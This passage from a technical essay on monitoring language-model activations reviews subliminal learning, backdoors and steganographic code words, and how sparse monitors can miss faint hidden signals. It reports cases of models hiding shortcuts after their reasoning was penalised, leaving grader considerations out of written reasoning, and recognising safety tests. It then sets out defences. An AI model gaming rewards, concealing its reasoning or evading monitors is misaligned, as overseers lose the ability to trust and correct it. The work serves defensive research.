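3. Delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model without that system prompt, on these replies.
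5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\delta$. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how fast each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^{\mathsf{T}}J\delta$, and

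$$\delta \cdot (J^{\mathsf{T}}J\delta) = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument fits a teacher that acquired its trait through training better than one that got it only from a system prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

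In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the shared starting point matters. They trained thousands of students from the Pythia family, most with 160 million parameters, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the probability of naming the teacher's animal.

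| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The small effect in the last row is real, because 5,010 runs beat every control and chance would rarely produce more than 586. A shared start makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. A few runs in that row gained as much as 61 points, but the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models when the training data cover a wide range of subjects.

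### Why filtering the content failed

The filter in step 3 worked, since the remaining lists contained no words. Cloud and colleagues also had language models examine such data, and the models couldn't identify the trait.

Much of the signal in the numbers seems to travel through accidental connections that the teacher and student share as copies of the same model. Nobody could recognise such a signal by reading the data for its meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether transfer depends on meaningful associations, such as a teacher that prefers cats writing 9 more often because cats are said to have nine lives. They added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which should have weakened transfer if it depended on such associations. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model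 and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model.

A signal without meaning can still be concentrated, though. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that most of the transfer comes from a few "divergence tokens", places in the data where a teacher with a different trait would have written something else. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect.

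Tang and colleagues found a more diffuse signal in small models. They replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the sequences. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the form of the signal seems to vary between models.

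In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of on its text. Using only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position produced more transfer than using all 50,304, so in this case the signal survived without the tail that a top-k rule discards. Although the text never mentioned the animal, tokens related to it appeared in the teacher's top ten over a hundred times as often as in the original model's. Removing 43 animal names from the calculation reduced the transfer sharply, though not to zero.

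### A faint signal in the data, a strong one in the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the student's activations. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed one for the teacher by subtracting its average activation under a neutral system prompt from its average under the animal-loving one. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait from the student. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred.

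Each training example pushes the student only slightly along this direction, but the pushes add up. Suppose each one adds 0.05 along the teacher's vector, plus a random amount of typical size 1. After 10,000 examples, the consistent part totals 500 and the random part only about 100. Training thus works like the matched filter in the radio example, turning a signal that is diffuse in the data into a single direction in the activations.

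That direction can be easy to find. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect from the strongest direction in the student's weight changes, provided the changes were confined to fewer than 64 dimensions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying acquired traits from the weight changes and word directions from the original model, without access to the training data. Other researchers look for the signal before training by averaging a model's activations over a whole dataset, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

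Hadley and Gultepe dispute that a steering vector explains the usual experiment. When they added a steering vector to the teacher's activations, the students learned a clear vector that promoted words such as "Cats" and "Dogs". Students of teachers with a system prompt acquired the trait at least as well, but the average change in their activations did not match such a vector and mostly promoted unrelated tokens. Part of the disagreement may come from where each team measured. Blank and colleagues averaged over the prompt, up to the start of the answer, while Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the answer. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect came from computation at a few tokens of the system prompt, which an average over the answer could miss.

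Subliminal learning is strong evidence that training can pass on information that nobody meant to send and a content filter can't remove. It is weaker evidence for the fifth premise. The student names its new favorite animal when asked, so it isn't concealing the preference. In most of the experiments that have located the trait inside the student, the trait was fairly concentrated.

A by-product could still be a signal that matches no labelled feature in any dictionary. Blank and colleagues steered some teacher models with random vectors, which have no meaning, and the students learned those too. The students' activations and number lists shifted, but they acquired no recognisable trait.

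### The Gemini training incident

Signals that arise only as by-products of training have no tendency to stay below a monitor's threshold. Training could create that tendency if it used the monitor's output as feedback, because it would then reward anything that lowered the monitor's reading, even if the unwanted behaviour continued.

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

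Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

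If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted words about hacking would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half while it was growing. But the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so a monitor that looked for any mention would still have been useful.

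### From text to activations

Training against a monitor that reads activations creates the same incentive, and may make it stronger. A penalty on text usually gives training a single score for a whole response. But an activation monitor is typically a differentiable function of the model's internal state, so training can calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would affect the monitor's reading.

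However, a shortcut is harder to hide in activations than in written reasoning. A model can leave the shortcut out of its written reasoning and still compute it internally, so it loses little by the omission. If training suppresses the internal signal that the shortcut depends on, the model needs another signal to do the same job, and later layers must learn to use it.

The replacement does not have to be diffuse, either. It could be one strong direction missing from the monitor's dictionary, which a neuron could read as easily as the old one. Training could also spread the signal out, but the penalty would soon stop rewarding further spreading. In the running example, a signal with an energy of 100 could occupy 100 of the 10,000 components, with a size of 1 in each. The chance that any of these components crosses the max test's threshold of 4.3 is about 5%, so spreading the signal over all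 10,000 would gain almost nothing more. Selection by a sparse monitor therefore favours signals just faint enough to escape that monitor, and a different test that played no part in training might still detect them.

Penalizing a model's text might also affect activation monitors that were not used in training. The Jacobian lens measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to say a word, so training a model not to write "hack" could lower the lens's reading for "hack".

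An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supports this possibility. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without any interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Deleting the directions for these words largely reversed the improvement. In the Gemini run, by contrast, training changed what the model said but not how it behaved, and it is unknown whether the activations followed the words or the behaviour.

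### Instructions to ignore a concept

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether models can change the lens's readings on request. They had models copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as citrus fruit or the value of $3^2 - 2$. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" for the citrus task and "nine" followed by "seven" for the arithmetic task. None of these words appeared in the copied text.

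The researchers compared three conditions:

| Instruction | How often the concept appeared in the lens |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never |
| "Think about" the concept | In a substantial fraction of trials, generally more in larger models |
| "Ignore" the concept | Much less often, but more than with no instruction |

Models thus had a lower reading for a concept when told to ignore it than when told to think about it, but the reading didn't disappear. Mentioning the concept at all raised the reading, much as people asked not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Blunter instructions, such as "Don't think about" the concept, suppressed it even less.

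This is reassuring about one kind of evasion, in which a model keeps a concept out of the lens because it was instructed to. It doesn't settle what training could do, because a penalty, unlike an instruction, changes the model's weights over many steps.

The models also didn't need the concept to copy the sentence, so a lower reading could mean that they were processing it less, not that they had moved it elsewhere. A direct test of hiding would require a model to use a concept in its answer while keeping the reading low. In the trials with categories and arithmetic, a concept counted as present only if it was the lens's top word at some layer and position. This rule works like a max test, so it would have missed a concept that stayed faintly active throughout.

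### Signals that a developer plants

A developer, or someone who tampers with a model, could plant a hidden signal without feedback from a monitor during training. If they know the monitor's rule, they could choose a signal that stays below its threshold and use it only rarely, when repeated observation helps least. Deliberate planting is therefore the most direct route to the fifth premise, but it requires someone with both the skill and the motive.

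An attacker may not need access to the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Hadley and Gultepe warn that attackers could use it to tamper with training data. A reader would then learn nothing from the numbers, but training on them might still produce a concentrated signal inside the student.

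The lens can reveal behaviour that was deliberately trained into a model. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens displayed "secretly" and "trick". In a model trained to get high scores from the flawed automated judges that grade its answers, it displayed "reward" and "bias". Neither model was trained to hide its behaviour from the lens.

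In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant some kinds of behaviour that no efficient test can detect. So even a monitor with access to the weights may be unable to recognise a code they contain in a feasible amount of time. The proof concerns deliberate design, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a signal. It also leaves open whether a defence could remove a planted signal without detecting it.

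### Pressures against faint signals

A faint signal has to survive changes in its context, but subliminal learning often weakens or disappears when the prompt or the teacher's data changes. In the wolf experiment, the 50.4% applied only when the student was tested with the same system prompt used in training. The figure fell to 12.9% with an empty prompt and 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Shuffling or paraphrasing the teacher's data has also eliminated the effect in several models.

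The training method also affects transfer. LoRA is a common technique that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model with a suitable learning rate, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Results also conflict for the same model. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe found that their Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

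This fragility is only indirect evidence about signals inside a single model. In subliminal learning, a trait has to pass to another model through a list of numbers, whereas a layer can write a signal directly to a later layer in the same network. If that signal helped the model earn rewards, training would also keep repairing it, as it would not for an accidental trait.

A diffuse signal is also hard to learn because one part of the network must write it and another must read it. Neither part is useful without the other, so there is little training pressure to strengthen either at the start. Tang and colleagues saw a similar dependence between teacher and student models. The amount of transfer was roughly the product of how well the teacher could transmit a preference and how well the student could acquire it, and the two abilities developed at different times.

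Diffuse and concentrated signals both need one component to write them and another to read them. For a single linear step, a diffuse signal is hardly more difficult to learn, since the axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary. Nonlinear steps add difficulty because a faint signal has less margin over interference. Without a monitor in the training loop, a diffuse signal has no advantage to offset that difficulty, so training should favor the stronger signal.

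Keeping monitors out of training is therefore the simplest protection, but their feedback can still enter indirectly. A developer might train ten versions of a model and release the one that raises the fewest alarms. This favours concealment much more weakly than a penalty at every training step. If one version in ten hid its misbehaviour by chance, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of the ten did so, and the developer might well choose it. If only one in a million did, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000. Choosing among finished models can select a form of concealment that easily arises by chance, but it can't build up a complicated one step by step, as a penalty during training could.

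### Deployed models

No one has publicly reported a deployed model that makes decisions through a diffuse signal below a monitor's threshold. The Gemini run involved text, and Google didn't release the model. The subliminal learning experiments used student models that researchers had trained for the purpose.

The closest report from a released system card concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic's April 2026 system card describes a case in which the model was considering what an automated grader would check but did not mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic found this with a tool that translates activations into sentences, so the information was still readable in the activations.

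## How monitors can test or remove what they discard

A monitor can recover the part of an activation it discards by subtracting the part it reports from the full activation. Its operators can then test the discarded part or stop it from reaching later layers. They can also train models so that the monitor discards less.

### Reporting what is missing

The defence that takes the least computation is to report, with every verdict, how much of the activation the monitor discarded. For a sparse autoencoder, this is the squared length of the error $r = x - \hat{x}$ as a share of the activation's variance. Computing it takes one subtraction and one sum of squares.

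A small share doesn't guarantee a small effect, as the opening example showed. It is more informative to split the decision itself. At the last layer, with the rescaling factor held fixed, the difference between two logits is

$$\Delta = u \cdot \hat{x} + u \cdot r,$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. In the opening example, the report would attribute −6 to the displayed part and +8 to the discarded part, so anyone could see that the displayed part doesn't explain the approval. At earlier layers the split isn't exact, because later nonlinear steps mix the two parts.

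The monitor can also check whether an error is larger than usual for that kind of activation. An unexpected increase would stand out about two to four times as clearly if the monitor first subtracted the error size estimated by a linear predictor like that of Engels and colleagues. But a signal that was already present when the operators fitted the predictor could look normal.

### Statistical tests on the discarded part

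Monitors can apply the energy test, principal component analysis and higher criticism to the discarded part of an activation as well as to the whole. Removing the reported features first can make these methods more sensitive, because those features account for much of the ordinary variation.

| Test | What it can find | Computation | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy test | Any added signal with enough total energy | One sum of squares per activation | The baseline variance is slightly wrong, or the signal replaces ordinary variation |
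| Principal component analysis | A pattern that recurs across activations | A running table of 16.8 million covariances for 4,096 components | The pattern is rare or keeps changing |
| Higher criticism | Small shifts in an unknown number of components | One p-value per component and a sort | The p-values are inaccurate, or the components are strongly correlated |

Higher criticism needs the most calibration. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution, so the monitor has to estimate each p-value from ordinary examples. To recognise a value that occurs once in 10,000 activations, it needs tens of thousands of examples. That is a small amount of text for a language model, but the text must resemble what the model will later receive.

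Principal component analysis would probably raise false alarms at first, because autoencoder errors already contain some directions that models use all the time but the dictionaries lack. The monitor should add those directions to its baseline and look for new ones. Engels and colleagues suggest building "low-rank dense side channels" into autoencoders, which would carry a small set of directions without a sparsity cut. The error would then contain less ordinary structure that could mask a hidden signal.

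### Dense probes

The statistical tests can show that something is present but not what it means. A dense probe, a linear probe with weights on all the components, can connect the discarded part to a particular decision. Its operators train it on $r$ to predict what the model will do, using the model's own answers as labels. They then check on new examples whether its predictions are better than those made from the reported features alone.

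In the running example, ten labelled activations are enough for a rough estimate of the signal's direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the true code. A probe along this direction reads new activations at 3 standard deviations and mistakes one decision for the other about once in 740 cases. Using the probe takes only one multiplication per component.

Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that dense linear probes and steering vectors also worked better on real models when his team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders helped the team form hypotheses about unexplained behaviour. Nanda also describes safety tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted the model's activations on prompts about talking to a real user from its activations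 on prompts about being tested. Removing the resulting direction made the model act less as if it were in a test.

A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it can't detect a message encoded as the product of two neurons or learn a decision that never occurs in its training examples. Probes also go out of date. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that their accuracy fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The information was still there, and a linear map fitted to pairs of old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases, so operators need to recalibrate their probes whenever they update the model.

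### Ablation in blocks

Ablation shows whether the model uses the discarded part. The monitor keeps the reported part $\hat{x}$, replaces the discarded part $r$ with the one from another prompt, and runs the later layers again. In the opening example, removing all the small contributions together would reverse the decision.

If the whole swap reverses a decision, smaller blocks can help to locate the cause. For 5,000 components that each add 0.001 logits, the effects are:

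| Block size | Number of blocks | Effect of each block |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 logits |
| 500 | 10 | 0.5 logits |
| 50 | 100 | 0.05 logits |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.001 logits |

Kramár and colleagues tested fixed blocks and a hierarchical version that groups blocks into larger ones. Large blocks are quick to screen but take a lot of computation to search inside, while small blocks take longer to screen. They used the blocks to find single components. For a diffuse signal, the search should stop while the blocks still have clear effects, because the smallest pieces would again look unimportant.

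Ablation measures the joint effect of one replacement on one prompt, including interactions, and doesn't guarantee the same result on other prompts. If the replacement comes from a prompt that carries the same hidden signal, the decision won't change, so the monitor should try several replacements, including some from prompts with the opposite decision. A swap can also reverse a decision because the replacement doesn't fit with the part the monitor kept. Swapping the discarded part between prompts that should get the same decision gives an estimate of how often this happens.

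### Readers of the whole activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a monitor that takes in the whole activation. It is the kind of tool that revealed Claude Mythos Preview's unwritten reasoning about a grader. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

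1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it in English.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close, while the reconstructor learns to predict more accurately.

Both parts first train on summaries of the text that produced the activations. Without this step, some early runs ended up producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

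Descriptions of this kind can reveal information that doesn't appear in a model's output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors using these descriptions discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

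Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four published versions. The descriptions captured the general subject well enough that a language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the statements.

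The reconstruction score does little to correct such errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to choose between true and false descriptions. It picked the true one in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 60% of the 35 comparisons where the rival differed by a single false claim, which is within the range of chance. Dingeto changed individual claims in descriptions and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them, although this method misses some real dependence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

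A verbalizer that reads the whole activation can still leave a diffuse signal out of its description. Training rewards the verbalizer for reducing the reconstruction error, so the reward for mentioning a signal is roughly proportional to the signal's share of the energy. The signal in the running example has about 1% of the energy, while these tools leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so a description could omit such a signal even if it determined a decision. The training also rescales every activation to length one, so the tool can't detect a general rise in energy.

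Lek and colleagues identify another blind spot. If $H$ is the activation after rescaling and $\mu(z)$ its average given a description $z$, the smallest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert.$$

The reward depends only on the average. If a description reveals that a hidden signal is present but not whether it is positive or negative, the two possibilities cancel and the extra information earns no reward. Lek and colleagues propose a different training method that can reward such information. In their tests, it kept the descriptions useful and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

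The tool also requires a lot of compute. Training a version for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 16 high-end graphics processors a day and a half, not counting the initial stage. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. The tool is better suited to describing a few activations that a less compute-intensive test has flagged.

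A monitor could also describe the difference between two models' activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models. Describing the difference revealed the word for most of the models. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes ordinary activity that both share, which eases the baseline problem, but it requires an original model that the operators trust.

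### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues measures whether a message helps its intended reader more than it helps an equally able outsider. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ is the receiver's gain from seeing the message and $I_{\text{sen}}$ the outsider's, the normalised gap is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

It is 0 when both gain equally and 1 when only the receiver gains. The auditor doesn't need to know what an innocent message looks like, so the method avoids the baseline problem that affects energy tests.

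In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips while using code words for heads and tails. One model used "Sun" and "Moon", and another also used "East" and "West". They then measured how much each model's written reasoning helped other models to predict the result:

| Writer of the reasoning | Outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uses four code words | Knows none | 0.92 |
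| Uses four code words | Knows two | 0.29 |
| Uses two code words | Knows none | 0.70 |
| Any of the models | The same model | About 0 |

The outsider lacks two code words in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps differ greatly. Counting unknown words is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the outsider can work out. Giving outsiders more time to reason reduced the gap, because they began to decipher the code.

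The gap also distinguishes hidden information from unusual writing. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The original model predicted the loan decisions from these summaries as accurately as the trained model did, at 88%. The tone carried information, but the original model could use it too, so there was no positive gap.

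Anwar and colleagues tested only text. They require that an auditor can replay the message to both readers, observe their decisions safely, and see the effects within the test. The discarded part of an activation meets the first condition, because an auditor could store it and feed it to different readers. The receiver would be the model's own later layers. Suppose these layers reproduce the model's normal decision 80% of the time from the reported part alone, and always when the discarded part is added. Their gain is 20 percentage points, which an auditor can measure by ablating the whole discarded part. If an outsider gains only 2 points from the same information, the normalised gap is (20 − 2)/20 = 0.9.

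Finding a suitable outsider is the difficult step. The later layers of an earlier version of the model might serve, after correcting for changes in its representations, but they may already be able to read the code. A newly trained reader can't yet read it, but if that reader is less capable than the model, there will be a gap even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing outsiders of different abilities. An outsider trained on enough labelled activations would eventually learn the code and close the gap, but the monitor would then have a working detector.

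This approach suits decisions that need only one bit, because the gap depends on how useful the information is, not how much there is. But the gap is an average over prompts, so a signal used once in 10,000 decisions would barely affect it unless the auditor already knew which prompts to examine. The approach also can't detect information that the model stores now and uses only after the test.

### Running on the reconstruction alone

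A stricter defence is to remove $r$ from the model's computation. The autoencoder reduces each activation to a short list of features, and later layers receive only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so everything that crosses that layer is in the monitor's report. In the running example, if 60 reported directions are unrelated to the signal, a matched filter's reading falls from 10 standard deviations to about 0.8.

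Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions makes the model less capable. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues estimated that when GPT-4 ran on reconstructions of a single layer from their autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A signal that arises and takes effect after that layer would escape, so the defence has to be repeated throughout the model. The losses then accumulate, as they did when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in a small model.

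The strengths of the reported features can also carry hidden information. Sixty strengths stored with 16 bits each take up 960 bits per token, and nobody reading the list would notice a pattern in the last digits. Rounding the strengths would remove most of this capacity but make the reconstruction less accurate.

### Adding noise

Noise can drown out a signal without anyone having to find it. In the running example, the code gives a reading of 10 standard deviations when each component has noise of variance 1. If the monitor adds noise of variance $v$, the reading becomes

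$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{1+v}}.$$

Cutting it to 1 requires adding noise with 99 times the original variance. Even then, the reader identifies the decision correctly 84% of the time.

Moderate noise does almost nothing to disrupt the hidden signal. Adding noise with three times the original variance halves the reading to 5, and the reader still hardly ever makes a mistake at that level. The noise weakens ordinary features just as much as the hidden signal, so the model would become incapable long before the signal became unreadable. Adding noise only to the discarded part would protect the reported features, but it would still damage ordinary information that the report leaves out.

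In return, the defence limits how much information can pass, however the model encodes it. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a signal with an energy of 100 spread over 10,000 components can carry at most about 72 bits per activation before the noise is added and 0.7 bits afterwards. The limit no longer holds if the model can strengthen the signal, and further training with the noise present would encourage this. Repetition also weakens the limit, because if the same signal appears at 25 tokens with independent noise, an attention head can average them and raise the reading from 1 back to 5.

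### Removing planted behaviour without finding it

Goldwasser's work of 2022 showed that some planted signals may be impossible to detect in a feasible amount of time. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defence can sometimes remove the planted behaviour without detecting the signal. The defence needs only the model's answers, so it doesn't matter whether the signal inside the model is diffuse or concentrated.

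The idea comes from random self-reducibility, a property of problems whose answer at one input follows from answers at random inputs. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and an attacker has made the model $h$ give wrong answers to certain inputs. The user picks a random $s$ and computes

$$h(x+s) - h(s),$$

which equals $f(x)$ whenever both answers are correct. The attacker can choose $x$ but not $s$, so the model sees two inputs that are unlikely to trigger the planted behaviour. If 1% of such random inputs trigger it, at least 98% of these calculations are correct, and the median of 25 is practically always right.

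The proofs assume that the correct answers have a certain structure. One method removes every backdoor if the correct answers are close to a function built from a few strong Fourier components. Another, more efficient method cleans the answer to a particular input if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Most requests to a language model have no such known structure. Adding a random offset to a prompt doesn't produce a second prompt with a related answer, and an open-ended request has no single correct answer to restore. The work shows that backdoors can sometimes be removed without first being detected, but it doesn't yet provide a defence for language models.

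### Training models that are easier to read

Another option is to limit a model's connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

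To measure the benefit, they searched each model for the smallest part, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple coding tasks. They fixed every component outside the circuit at its average value, which ablates the discarded part as a whole. When sparse and ordinary models performed equally well in training, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 components and 9 connections. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

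Models with sparse weights take a lot of compute to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. Making the weights sparser reduced ability at a given model size, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, but the connections between the two work like sparse autoencoders, so this approach again discards part of the signal.

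Sparse weights make a diffuse signal harder to use but don't rule it out. Suppose each neuron can read only ten components, and a decision depends on four thousand contributions of 0.002. No neuron can collect them all at once, so the network has to add them in stages:

| Stage | Number of sums | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would miss the first stage but display all 40 sums at the second. In an ordinary transformer, a single neuron could compute the final 8 directly from the small contributions.

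Attention can get around this limit because a head can add up information from thousands of tokens through a single connection. One of the sparse models does this to track how deeply a list is nested. A head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets, so each bracket contributes only a little. An attention map that drew only weights above 0.1 would show nothing on a long text. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that longer lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the prediction held. The training doesn't force the residual stream to be sparse either, because it restricts only what components read from it and write to it.

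Dingeto proposes a less drastic change, which keeps chosen information readable. During training, linear probes learn to predict specified content from the model's activations, and the model is also adjusted to reduce the probes' errors. In a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, new probes could then detect 64 chosen words almost perfectly. Prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), too little to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

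This training rewards the model for keeping information visible, the opposite of the incentive in the Gemini run. When an adversary rewrote descriptions of activations to make false claims look accurate, the probes still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% in a model without this training. But the method covers only content chosen in advance, and the model can still carry another signal elsewhere.

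### A worked monitoring plan

A service could combine a sparse report on every decision with a cheap test of the discarded part and occasional ablation. Suppose it handles a million decisions a day, and 100 of them depend on a hidden signal like the one in the running example, always with the same code. The plan would be:

1. Measure the baseline for each kind of task before release, and keep the results of every test out of training.
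2. For each decision, store the sparse report, the unexplained share and the energy of the discarded part. Flag the 0.1% of decisions with the highest energy.
3. Swap the whole discarded part in the 1,000 flagged decisions and in 1,000 chosen at random.
4. Where the swap reverses a decision, repeat it in 20 blocks and add the case to a pool.
5. Run principal component analysis on the pool. If a new direction appears, use it as a probe on all traffic and examine a few activations with a natural language autoencoder.

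If swaps also reverse 10% of ordinary decisions, the plan takes about 6,000 extra runs a day, or 0.6% of the total. But the energy test flags fewer than 1% of the hidden signals, so only about one a day reaches the pool, along with 200 ordinary reversals. Principal component analysis would need around 40,000 cases to separate the hidden signal from the noise, which would take 200 days to collect.

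Choosing which decisions to test by their consequences works much better. Suppose the hidden signal affects only actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting files or sending money, and that these make up 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 actions a day. The service can swap the discarded part in all of them. The pool then gains about 1,100 cases a day, of which 100 carry the signal, and the analysis needs fewer than 200 cases to find it. Even with 20 block swaps for every reversal, the extra runs are about 3% of the total.

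If the code changed every time, principal component analysis would fail, but the number of reversals in a day would still rise from about 1,000 to 1,090. That is 3 standard deviations above normal, provided the service knows its usual reversal rate to well within one percentage point. The service could also hold each of these actions until the swap is complete and ask a person to approve any that the swap reverses. This would stop most of the hidden decisions without identifying the signal, but somebody would have to review about 1,100 actions a day, nine-tenths of them harmless.
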